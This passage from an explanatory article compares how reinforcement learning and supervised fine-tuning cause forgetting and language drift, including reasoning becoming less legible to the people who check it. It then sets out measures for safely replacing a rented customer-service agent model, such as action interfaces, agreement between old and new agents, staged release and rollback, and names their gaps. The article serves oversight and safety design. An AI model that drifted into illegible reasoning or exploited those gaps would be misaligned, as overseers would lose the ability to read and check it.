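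The model that lost 34.6 points also doesn't fit a simple version of the theory. It had learned from the old model's own correct answers, which should lead towards the closest solution, yet its KL divergence was almost ten times that of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The answers may need to be fresh. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each training round, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. This takes more computing than a fixed set of examples, but less than generating answers at every step.

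Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where reinforcement learning again preserved more old skills than supervised fine-tuning, despite producing a larger KL divergence. This shows that KL divergence can mislead, but it doesn't directly test the relationship in *RL's Razor*, because they measured KL divergence on the old tasks and applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

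How much a model forgets also depends on which model wrote the examples it is trained on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on examples from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, which was probably more similar to the large one. On one difficult science test, the smaller Qwen model did better after supervised fine-tuning than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

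Developers can also mix old cases into the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. In that model, supervised training on new data alone eventually reduces the old behaviour's share to zero, while a mixture with 10% old data preserves a share of exactly 10%. The method requires data from the old tasks, so it can't protect behaviour in situations that nobody recorded.

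### Rewarding only the final answer

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on language drift, while reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer does not. They measure language drift as the average KL divergence, KL(human language ‖ model output).

Suppose people explain a certain refund with a plain sentence 90% of the time and with an obscure abbreviation 10% of the time. A model that always makes the right decision earns the same reward whichever it writes:

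| Model's probability of the plain sentence | Language drift in nats | TV from human language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.899 |
| 1 in a million | 12.1 | 0.900 |
| 1 in a trillion | 24.5 | 0.900 |

Drift is "unbounded" here partly because KL divergence has no upper limit. Even as the divergence grows, a reader would hardly notice any difference between the first row and the last.

Supervised fine-tuning has a finite bound because the log loss penalises low probabilities for the reasoning in the examples, but the bound can be too high to guarantee anything about legibility. If some text is 1,000 times as common in human language as in the training examples, the bound is at least 999 nats.

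These theorems are compatible with *RL's Razor*. They cover every run in which the reward never falls or the supervised loss never rises, including runs that no real algorithm would produce. *RL's Razor* concerns the solution that training tends to find, and measures distance from the old model instead of from human language. If the old model wrote legibly, a new model that stays close to it should also write legibly.

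Keeping a new model close to the old one is harder on tasks the old one rarely solves. If the old model solves a problem with probability $p$, any new policy that always solves it has a divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})$ of at least $-\ln p$. This minimum is 0.69 nats if the old model succeeds half the time and 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Sullivan and Koller suggest that language drift arises mainly on such unfamiliar tasks.

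Researchers trained three small models on school maths problems, then tested how legible their reasoning was by asking other models to guess each answer from part of it. The Llama and Gemma models had originally solved about 8% and 3% of the problems, and their reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen, which had already solved about 61%, legibility was almost the same after either method. This supports the hypothesis, but with only three models and one dataset, some other difference between the models could be the cause.

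Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift restricts the highest achievable reward, because people sometimes give wrong answers and a model that never does has an infinite KL divergence from human language. But a model can be nearly perfect without drifting far. If people are wrong 10% of the time, a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time needs to differ from them by only 0.37 nats in its answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much accuracy developers would lose by requiring legible reasoning, and the experiments didn't test this. In practice they may lose some, since a penalty for mixing languages made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning more readable but lowered its performance.

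None of these experiments measured both old skills and legibility in the same models, so a developer who needs both would have to test for both.

### Replacing a model that the operator can't train

The shop usually has neither the weights of a rented model nor the old model's full output probabilities, so it has to control the replacement from outside:

| Measure | Does it bound drift? | Does it limit the consequences? |
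|---|---|---|
| Adapted prompts | No, though they can reduce drift that tests have revealed | Not by themselves |
| Fixed action interface | Only by ruling out actions that aren't on the list | Yes, if it also limits amounts |
| Parallel running, with only the old agent acting | No, it measures drift | Yes, during the trial |
| Acting only when both agents agree | Yes, no covered action becomes more likely in any situation | Yes |
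| Staged release | Yes for the service as a whole, but not for customers who get the new agent | Yes |
| Rollback | No | Yes, for damage that the shop can still prevent or reverse |

Adapting the prompt can fix a known problem, such as a new model that waits for clarification overnight, but the shop should check the final version on fresh cases. Suppose it tries 20 versions on the same 300 complaints, and each version's true rate of disagreement with the old agent is 1%. A single version has a 5% chance of showing no disagreement on those complaints. If the versions' results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will show none.

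A fixed action interface is a program that accepts only certain actions in a set format and checks them before carrying them out. If it has no command for deleting accounts, the agent can't delete one however the model changes. Limits of £50 per refund and £1,000 per day also cap the possible loss. Within those limits, the agent could still go from refunding one customer in ten to refunding everyone. The interface also does little to control the wording of messages, and it offers little protection if one of its commands lets the agent run any program.

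Running the old and new agents in parallel limits how often the shop takes an action, provided it acts only when both agents choose that action. If the old agent chooses it with probability $p$ and the new one independently chooses it with probability $q$, the shop carries it out with probability $pq$, which is never more than $p$. In any situation where the old agent would make a deletion once in a million times, the shop makes it at most that often. This method requires running two models and having a person handle the disagreements. It also blocks the new agent's improvements along with its mistakes, so it makes most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

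In a staged release, the shop sends a small random share of complaints to the new agent and increases the share if all goes well. If complaints don't influence one another, a 1% share keeps the total variation distance (TV) between the old service and the mixed one to at most 0.01 per complaint, however long each task is and however badly the new agent behaves. This bound doesn't protect the customers who get the new agent, and it rises with the share until, at 100%, it no longer limits how much the service can change.

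Small stages also provide little evidence. If the shop gets 5,000 complaints a month, a 1% stage gives the new agent only 50, and a month without a serious mistake rules out only rates above about 6%. At 10%, a month without one rules out rates above 0.6%. Staging helps most when mistakes take time to discover. If the new agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of complaints and each takes a week to discover, it will make about 12 in that week in a full release, but only about one at 10%.

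Rollback means switching back to the old model after a problem. It can't recover money already paid out or messages already sent, and it works only while the old model is available, which is until 11 December for GPT-5. Before switching to the new model, the shop should save the agent's notes along with its prompts and settings, because otherwise the old model would have to resume from the new one's notes. But if the shop restores the old notes, the agent will have no record of any refunds the new model promised.
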